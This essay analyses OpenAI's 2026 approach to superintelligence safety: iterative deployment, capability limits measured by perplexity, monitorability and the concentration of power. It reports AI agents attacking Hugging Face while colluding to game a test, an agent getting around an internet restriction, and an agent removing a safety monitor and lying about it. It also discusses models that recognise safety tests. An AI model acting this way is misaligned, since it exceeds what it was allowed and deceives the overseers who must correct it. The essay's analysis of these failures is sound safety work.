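The company's experience lends this some support. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI says that a new model misbehaved during internal use and that the company then paused it. Staff turned the failures into tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since a harmful sequence can be made up of steps that each look harmless. They found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. Staff would have struggled to write such tests without first running the model.

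Learning from mistakes works only if someone can correct them afterwards. If each of ten releases carried a 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10 percent, and no lesson from it would help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, makes this objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it, whereas OpenAI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn on the way.

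The defence also fails if lessons from weak models do not apply to strong ones. A model that cannot deceive its testers provides little evidence about one that can. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". The defence fails too if new models arrive faster than people can learn from the old ones, which becomes more likely as AI does more of the research. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions and mostly criticised those assumptions.

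Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the company places the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the document tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2, also accused the company of rewriting its history. He sees that release as an early case of iterative deployment, not excessive caution, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, a developer can learn step by step and still hold a model back until it has evidence that the model is safe.

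### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, the agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face, but they tried to succeed in the test by means that nobody had authorised.

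Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

OpenAI responded with several pauses. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall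 Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The failures also involved released models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) cites OpenAI's October disclosure that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

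A defender of iterative deployment can argue that it worked, because people noticed the failures, stopped, made changes and published what they had learned, and nothing irreversible happened. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will sometimes give up a launch over safety. But the victim disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and the August changes did not prevent the September incident.

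The incidents also show a flaw in the order of Altman's two steps. He wants people to solve alignment before they make superintelligence widely available, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that got past its internet restriction were still in testing or training, so limiting only public access would not have stopped them. A company needs safeguards in place before it trains or tests a model, and the essays do not mention any.

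### Altman's turn towards pacing

Altman's public statements moved in that direction in the second half of 2026. In an August interview, he said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He added that society and the model would evolve together, much as he had written in *Three Observations*.

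OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a process so unlike human development that nobody can assume it follows human principles by default. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

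Pachocki also argued that other people's AI will be dangerous, and that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage on his blog and dated it 7 September (Willison, 2026). The argument has a limit, because a defensive AI that its owners cannot control adds to the danger, as the July agents did.

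On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow down. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Two days later he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in one person or company (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). At the United Nations Security Council that month, he said developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that the systems will remain under human control. This rule is much stricter than the plan in *The Gentle Singularity* because it applies before training and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

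In early November he wrote that people should not hand control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown. A company can slow down and still release models, so the report does not prove hypocrisy. But nobody can check whether a company has slowed down unless it says how fast it would otherwise have gone.

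### A limit on superintelligence

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. They want companies and countries to keep competing, because competition drives progress and prevents one company from holding all the power, but to agree on common standards for superintelligence.

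The essays propose that those standards should limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. The permitted level of intelligence could rise as people become more capable, for instance with better tools, and as confidence in safety techniques grows. The essays also propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

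OpenAI now argues for a limit on how far AI should go because, even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A government might, for example, rely on an AI adviser whose economic plans always work. If officials could no longer follow its reasoning, they would approve each plan because the last one had succeeded. They could still refuse a plan but would have no basis for doing so, and they could not detect a slow change in the adviser's aims. This argument revises Altman's June 2025 plan, which treated alignment as the last obstacle before spreading superintelligence widely. He wrote then only that "we are about to find out" how far AI could go, but he now wants society to decide first how far it should go.

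Altman had suggested a limit before. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. It also called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems and require audits. Neither idea appears in the three essays on the coming singularity. The 2026 proposal again includes a limit on capability, but it does not include an authority to inspect systems.

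Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI often has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They end by saying that OpenAI wants every leading developer to commit to giving up superintelligence altogether if building it would mean that people lose control of their future. They do not specify what evidence would show that control was at risk and so put the commitment into effect.

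Anthropic took more concrete steps at about the same time. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. On the day OpenAI's essay appeared, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

### How perplexity works

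OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests to measure models against the limit. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had argued for perplexity as a measure.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure perplexity, testers give the model a text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that did come next. With *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for those probabilities:

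log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better.

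A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. An efficient code stores a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and in two bits if the probability was 1/4. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of building a model, as training a compressor on a very large body of data. He thinks most later techniques make use of the intelligence that pretraining produces.

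OpenAI's scores come from text held out from its internal code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
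| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known; Pachocki expects "transformative" abilities |

A model that predicts OpenAI's code with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at that level, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could bring many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts work on monitoring will keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

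### Why monitorability comes first

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how far people can tell what a model is doing and why. Today's monitors depend heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This monitoring works only while the written reasoning reflects what produces the model's behaviour. Pachocki expects such methods to get worse and models to get better at recognising when people are testing or training them.

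If a model can recognise a safety test, passing it can be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose testers think a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that a safe model always passes their test. If an unsafe model passes only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 91 percent. If an unsafe model can recognise the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 53 percent. The testers would see the same result in both cases. Unless a developer can tell why a model behaved well, it can't use good behaviour in tests to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

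Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. Nobody has built one that works on the most capable models, or can say how long that would take. Honoring such a limit could therefore mean stopping for years, so the proposal is serious, but companies would be tempted to reinterpret it.

### Would a perplexity limit work?

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.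 A simple perplexity limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

Developers can solve this problem by dividing the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on tokens. The word in the example takes four bits in both models, so if it is eight bytes long, both score half a bit per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure. He also published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a Microsoft model, which is directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokens and test data. Developers would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

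Progress that perplexity does not measure is harder to deal with. A model that reasons step by step can do far more than the same model answering at once, but its perplexity stays the same. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same. In those years OpenAI developed its reasoning models and its agents became useful. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. He and OpenAI propose using perplexity with other measurements, but then the protection depends on what those measurements are.

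The score also becomes harder to interpret as it falls. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but only an eighth if it is 0.3. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports Pachocki's warning that, near the minimum, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Regulators would therefore have to set thresholds closer together there without knowing the right spacing.

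In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objects that predicting text is not the same as being dangerous, and that perplexity does not show what an agent will do with access to other software. He would rather test whether agents complete tasks, respect the limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. Those tests measure danger more directly, but a model that recognises them can pass them, and developers can test only for abilities they have thought of. Perplexity is less direct but harder for a model to game, and it can indicate that a model is likely to have new abilities before anyone knows what they are. Using both kinds of measurement therefore works better than using either alone.

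Perplexity is also poorly suited to setting a limit "relative to people", because OpenAI's essay gives no human score for comparison. Even if it did, that score might not reflect programming skill, since a good programmer may be bad at guessing the next token in someone else's code. Perplexity can be used to rank models against each other but not to measure how far any of them is ahead of a person.

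Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities that matter. He added that companies would keep discovering better methods during a pause, so capability could jump when it ended. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before models go into use. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is not enough. He would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules. A METR staff member, speaking for himself, considered perplexity a better basis for a limit than computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

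PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim that the company was not yet making a specific proposal. OpenAI can't set a common limit alone, and by late November only Microsoft had published a comparable score. thezvi urged Anthropic to publish one too, but acknowledged that it might have a legal reason to wait, because it had just sold shares to the public and its communications were restricted until 14 December.

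## Who would control superintelligence and share its gains?

Even if developers agree to limit how capable AI may become, somebody will own the systems within that limit and decide who gets to use them. Altman sees dangers here in all three essays. Scarce chips and energy could make AI a tool of the rich and a cause of war, governments could use it to control their people, and capital could gain at labour's expense. He also wants superintelligence "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The table shows who he expects to act on each danger, how and when.

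| Aim | Who acts | By what means | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI from serving mostly the rich | "We" | Build more chips and power supply | Not stated |
| Avoid mass surveillance | AI developers | More individual control, more open models | As AGI gets closer |
| Keep capital and labour in balance | Nobody named | "Early intervention", not described | Early |
| Give everyone AI | Nobody named | Lower costs, perhaps a compute budget | By 2035 |
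| Keep superintelligence out of too few hands | Nobody named | Make it cheap and widely available | After solving alignment |
| Set "broad bounds" on its use | "Society" | Start with a conversation | The sooner the better |

Altman names no institution, law, tax or vote. The last row shows why that matters. ChatGPT has users in many countries, and their governments disagree about what people may say and read. If OpenAI applies one set of bounds everywhere, it is choosing some societies' views over others'. If it applies each country's rules, authoritarian governments will set the bounds for their citizens, which is the outcome Altman most wants to avoid.

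### Scarcity and surveillance

Altman's warning about war assumes that countries would fight over AI because it was scarce. More chips would reduce conflict over AI's services, but not over military advantage. Suppose one country has ten gigawatts of computing capacity and its rival has five. If both double their capacity, both can run better hospitals without taking anything from each other. But if the two governments mainly want the stronger army, the first country still has twice as much capacity as its rival, and the rival has as much reason to worry as before.

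The price cuts Altman counts on would also make the mass surveillance he fears in *Three Observations* cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people. If someone today sends and receives 10,000 words a day, or about 13,000 tokens, an AI could read all of it for less than three cents a day at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens. Doing this for 80 million people would cost about $780 million a year, and a tenfold fall in prices would cut that to $78 million.

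Publishing more models does not prevent this, because a government can download them as easily as a dissident can. Citizens could use AI to encrypt their messages or expose corrupt officials, but software can't protect them from a government willing to arrest them. Altman doesn't mention the independent courts and limits on police powers that can provide this protection.

### Access without ownership

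Altman hopes that low prices will spread most of the gains widely. He writes that "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" could do this without any special policy. Historical evidence supports this hope. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. Most of the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell.

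Altman's example is the transistor, whose makers people rarely think about. He is right that its gains spread widely, but when he wrote this in February 2025, the AI chip designer Nvidia was already one of the world's most valuable companies.

Low prices spread the benefits of using AI, but not the income from owning it. A freelance translator with a cheap AI tool can work much faster, but so can every other translator, and many clients will no longer need a translator at all. Those clients save money. The translator also pays less for many things, but has lost most of their income, which cheap access to AI does not replace.

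Few companies can afford to own the equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Some of this money pays for things other than AI. The scale is similar at OpenAI, whose Stargate project involves 10 gigawatts of computing for $500 billion, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). At that price, a newcomer would need $50 billion for a single gigawatt. People with pension funds may own small stakes in the listed companies, but the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of household-owned shares.

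The economist Kaushik Basu worries that AGI will reduce labour's share of income. This can happen even while workers get richer. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. If output grows fivefold and labour's share falls to 20 percent, workers get 100 and owners get 400. Workers earn two thirds more, while owners earn ten times as much. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's early investors, told Fortune (2026) that the balance of income would tilt dramatically from labour towards capital.

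In a joint interview with Greg Brockman, Altman described a world with perhaps ten trillionaires in which "the floor comes way up, but inequality gets worse", as quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*. He also described a world with less inequality and less total prosperity, and did not rule out either.

A higher floor would make the first world acceptable to many people if money bought only luxuries, but it also buys political influence. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $16 billion on the 2024 American federal elections, which is 1.6 percent of a trillion dollars. A trillionaire could match that total at every election for the rest of his life with little effect on his fortune. Altman's concern about concentrated power is therefore hard to separate from the distribution of wealth, which low prices do little to change.

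### What would a compute budget buy?

The compute budget is the essays' one concrete idea for sharing AI. Altman suggests giving everyone on Earth enough computing to use a lot of AI, but he doesn't say how much or who would pay. At $10 a month for each of 8.2 billion people, it would cost nearly $1 trillion a year, more than the four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, $10 buys a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. That is plenty for a student, but OpenAI's heaviest user uses 100,000 times as many tokens in a month.

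If prices keep falling, the same million tokens from a 2026 model will soon cost very little. A student learning algebra doesn't need anything newer, but a small business competing with a large one may need the best model available, and the best models have become more expensive to run.

The form of the computing budget matters as much as its size. If OpenAI gave people computing on its own machines, it could change the model, tighten the rules or close an account, and the recipient would have nowhere else to spend the allowance. A government voucher that any provider had to accept would let people switch. In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman suggested that people could resell or donate their share of a future model's computing. A share that people can sell is closer to a basic income, and its value would rise if computing became scarce. But people short of money would tend to sell first,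 so the computing could end up with a few buyers.

The AI Corner reports that Brockman hopes universal access to computing would create an extreme meritocracy without redistribution. Equal access would remove one advantage of the rich, but they would still have more data, more land, better contacts and more money to act on the AI's advice.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper comes closer to sharing ownership than the essays do. Besides its tax proposals, it suggests a public wealth fund that would pay citizens from the growth of AI, The Decoder reports. AI companies would partly finance the fund, according to Fortune. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent a year would give each American adult about $150 a year. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $80 trillion, more than the American stock market was worth in 2025. So the fund could pay people much only if AI made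 companies vastly more valuable, or if governments put in far more than AI companies are likely to offer. A national fund would also leave out most of the world, although Altman promises the benefits to everyone on Earth.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces these ideas by warning that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". Ten months earlier, Altman had expected gradual changes to add up to a new social contract. Some critics regard the proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). A company can sincerely want a wealth fund and still benefit when a tax debate that no legislature will settle for years draws attention away from rules it would face soon.

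Altman's favourite comparison since then, electricity, gives a better idea of what wide distribution takes. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, ask readers to imagine electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Although electricity was already cheap in the cities, only about one American farm in ten had it in the mid-1930s, because private power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government then created an agency, supported by legislation, that lent money for rural lines, much of it to cooperatives owned by their customers. With this help, more than nine farms in ten had electricity by the mid-1950s.

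### Wide access and misuse

In 2026 OpenAI chose not to give everyone full access to one of its models. On 1 September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

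A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Suppose a billion people use a model and one in a million wants to attack something. If each of those 1,000 people has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, there will be about ten serious attacks. Society can recover from ten data thefts, but perhaps not from one engineered pandemic. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) accepts that powerful models could make it easier to create a new pathogen, and says he can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

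Giving defenders access first has a clear advantage in software. Maintainers of a widely used program can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update, whereas an attacker who finds it first can use it against all of them. But a small group can't examine all the world's code. In October, AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that people had missed for about 20 years. Altman told Cheeky Pint that one reason for the delay was that people "just hadn't really used" the models "to go look at everything". A small website's owner who can't get the strongest model has to wait for someone else to check the code.

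In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this need for defenders is a reason for broad access. He calls concentration of power the greatest risk and warns that the proposed controls on misuse could lead to totalitarianism. He says he would change his mind if he believed a model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. This test is reasonable but would be hard to apply in time, because the first convincing evidence of such a model might be the damage it does.

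The restriction on Astra also means that OpenAI currently decides which hospitals, banks and governments count as trustworthy defenders. The stronger the ability it holds back, the more power it has over those who want it. Altman's first principle in April was that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves, and this looks like a key decision. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals, which would keep the restriction without letting the seller choose who gets access.

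The restriction may not last. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* notes that most major Chinese AI companies publish their models for anyone to download. OpenAI's refusals give defenders time until somebody publishes a model as good at hacking as Astra. After that, the refusals will stop only people who haven't downloaded that model.

### From one "machine god" to a trillion AIs

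In the essays, Altman opposes concentrated power mainly by calling for wide access. In 2026 he also began to argue for many AI systems. In a July interview reported by The Indian Express, he described the fight of the moment as "AI authoritarianism or liberty". By authoritarianism he meant making one model, or the company behind it, "the machine god" in response to real safety and economic problems. He called some rivals' visions "quite terrifying" and said that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety, it had been "a long-term net loss".

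A month earlier, he and Pachocki had given a good counterexample in a footnote. They wrote that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. All of these limit what drivers or manufacturers may do. Altman may have meant political freedoms, such as freedom from arbitrary search, for which his claim is easier to defend. But then his claim is not an argument against AI safety rules that work like driving licences.

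Altman has been less consistent about whether he wants many AI providers or only many users. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that his April principles offered wide access for users, not a variety of competing providers, which would let OpenAI stay at the centre and still call the result decentralised. Two former employees quoted by MyJoyOnline say he told staff soon after ChatGPT's release that OpenAI could become "the most important company in the history of Silicon Valley", which suggests he would not mind that position. By November he had answered the criticism, at least in words. In NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, he says "I don't think only us having it is good either" and prefers several companies with different approaches.

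Altman explained his reasons most fully to Cheeky Pint. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Altman thinks society is robust because many people collaborate and keep one another in check. He used to fear that AI would tend towards one central mind, but now thinks teams of agents that check and compete with each other are more promising.

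The weakness of this argument is that a trillion agents may not make a trillion independent judgments. People check each other's mistakes well when they make different ones. Agents that run on the same model share its training and may share its blind spots. Let *n* be the number of agents and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. As judges, they are then only as reliable as this number of fully independent ones:

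*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A trillion agents count as a trillion if *ρ* is zero, but as only ten if *ρ* is 0.1, and adding another trillion then changes almost nothing. The number of different developers and training methods therefore matters far more than the number of agents. Having laboratories use each other's AIs as checks, as Naam suggests, would help. Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

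Parekh reports that Altman thinks that, besides a large number of AIs, people will eventually need real confidence that the models are aligned and want people to stay in control. A trillion AIs would be a good protection against one person or company seizing power if people had that confidence, but otherwise having so many would just make them harder to switch off.

### The three endgames

In mid-October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race to superintelligence could end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Other outlets have relayed the details.

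- **An international inspector.** A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing the world uses. Altman reportedly favours this one.
- **The "Demis plan".** The leading laboratories would merge into one organisation, like the physics centre CERN, and supply models to member countries. Altman named it after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
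- **The "Eliezer plan".** One developer wins the race to self-improving AI and grows so rich that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

Infobae interprets the melting to mean that the winner would cut its rivals off from chips. The name is a little unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave burning all the GPUs as an example of the drastic act that might be needed to stop others from building a deadly AI, and he now campaigns for an international ban.

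The inspector fits Altman's support for plurality best, since companies could go on competing under common rules. But the nuclear agency can inspect only where governments let it in, and it refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI laboratories, each have a veto. Still, few companies can make the best chips and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could at least measure computing power. An authority that rationed the world's computing would have great power itself, and Altman has not said who would hold it to account.

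The merger would end the race, so nobody would have to release a system early to keep up. But it would also create the single owner that Altman warns against. Whether the merged organization would be better than one dominant company depends on how many governments control it and whether any of them can withdraw and take the models.

Unlike the other two endings, the third doesn't require anyone's agreement. It happens if a developer gets far enough ahead, and OpenAI is itself trying to automate AI research. Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. If every laboratory reasons this way, all of them will race towards the ending he calls terrible. According to Infobae, OpenAI plans to choose within a year which path to promote.

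Current efforts are much smaller. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which is due to start around the end of 2026. It is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia object that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller rivals. They have a point, because a $50 million safety audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but all of it at one that earns $50 million. Meta and Nvidia also have their own interests, since Meta competes with the three laboratories and Nvidia sells chips to their challengers.

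Competition law complicates matters because it normally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will sell. According to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Altman wrote in September that companies did not need to wait for an "anti-trust exemption" before starting work on safety. That is probably true for shared tests but less clear for an agreement to slow down. The White House has set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but it concentrates on how companies report hacks and rogue models and is not responsible for deciding who should own superintelligence.

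### Losing influence without a rebellion

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose power even if all of these bodies did their work. They reason that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and films and religions need people to make them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can prosper while paying little attention to what people want.

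People could lose control to AI without anyone intending it and without any AI disobeying. Suppose companies that leave decisions to AI grow 30 percent a year while those with human managers grow 3 percent. If the AI-run companies start with 1 percent of the market, they will have half within 20 years, even if every owner would have preferred to keep human managers. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another. Workers who have lost their economic importance can't strike effectively for political rights, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as has happened in some oil states.

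Spreading power among many owners doesn't prevent this, because competition between them drives the process. For example, Altman's trillion AIs would outnumber people by more than 120 to one, so nearly all the members of society checking each other would be machines.

People can keep political power without being economically useful if the law gives it to them. Pensioners do little paid work but still have a great deal of influence in most democracies because they vote. But they depend on police, judges and civil servants, who have a reason to protect pensioners' rights because they expect to grow old themselves. A state with automated officials would lose that restraint, which is a reason to keep people in those posts even when machines are cheaper.

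People could also keep some influence through ownership, as shareholders influence companies without working for them. Those who owned part of the AI economy would keep an income and some votes on how to run it. The wealth fund therefore matters for more than its small payments, provided citizens get voting rights along with the dividends. Even so, their shares would have value only if a government enforced their property rights.

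The best reply is that an aligned AI would warn people about what was happening and help them stop it. A personal AI that served only its owner might not be enough, since it could advise each business owner to automate because the others were doing so. But Altman defines alignment as acting on what people "collectively really want over the long-term", and few people want to become irrelevant, so alignment in that sense would prevent gradual disempowerment almost by definition. Kulveit and colleagues have in effect shown that meeting Altman's definition would take both better-trained models and rules that hold competitors back.

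Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that deciding "what is worth doing" will be a key long-term role for people. To keep that role, people would need the means to overrule a profitable system that was doing something else.

### Inevitability as a claim to power

Some critics think Altman's way of describing the future already shifts power to companies like his. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, treats the story that superintelligence is inevitable as a political claim. If the technology is coming whatever anyone does, voters can no longer ask whether to build it, only how to adapt and which company should lead. Altman's claim that humanity is "past the event horizon" can be read this way.

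The forecast could be right despite this criticism. A person can profit from a true prediction, and if one company stopped, others would probably continue. But Altman himself gave evidence against inevitability in June 2026, when he and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary. If governments can slow development, its speed is a political decision, and people who have to live with the result can reasonably expect a say in it.

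Altman acknowledged some of this discontent to Cheeky Pint. He said his field had not done a great job explaining why the potential downsides are worth it, and that people picture a future with no job and no control. Explaining the choice better would not give them control, but his April principle that democratic processes should settle the key decisions would do so if OpenAI let a public body overrule the company on important ones, such as who gets Astra's full abilities or when to train its successor.
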